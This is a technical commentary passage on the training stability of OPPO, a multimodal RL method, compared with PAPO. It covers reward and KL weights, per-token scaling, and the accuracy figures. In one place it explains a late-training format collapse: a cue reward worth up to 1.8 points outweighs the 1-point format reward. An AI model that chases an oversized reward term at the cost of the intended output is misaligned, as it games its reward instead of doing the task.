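OPPO's training can fail even without the KL term. In the experiments on the cue reward alone, a reward weight $\alpha$ of 0.6 caused the response format to collapse late in training, so the researchers chose 0.5. The collapse probably happened because the cue reward, which gives one point for each of three types of cue, can add up to 1.8 points at a weight of 0.6, while the correct format earns only 1.

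The scores show no sign of this collapse. At a weight of 0.6, the model averaged 79.51% on the emotion tasks, slightly above the 79.45% at 0.5, and mentioned more of the annotated cues. Han and colleagues don't say whether they measured those scores before or after the collapse.

Raising the KL weight from 0.008 to 0.010 had a milder effect. Accuracy fell by a few points on questions about hidden video and sound. It also fell from 86.4% to 84.8% on sentiment tasks, but rose from 78.9% to 80.4% on basic emotions.

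These weights can have a stronger effect per token than PAPO's numerically larger ones, because OPPO's formula sums the divergences of the selected tokens while PAPO's averages over the response. In a 100-token response, PAPO's weight of 0.02 amounts to 0.0002 per token. If OPPO's code follows its formula, each selected token has a weight of 0.008, 40 times as much. OPPO also uses a reference penalty four times as strong as PAPO's, which may help it tolerate the larger weight per token.

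Han and colleagues argue that applying the KL term only to evidence tokens makes training substantially more stable than applying it to every token. Their comparison doesn't test this directly. The two versions with a KL term on every token finished training with normal emotion scores of about 79%, and the researchers report no collapse in either. They also didn't test OPPO with a KL weight above 0.010, so it is unknown how high the weight could go before training collapsed.
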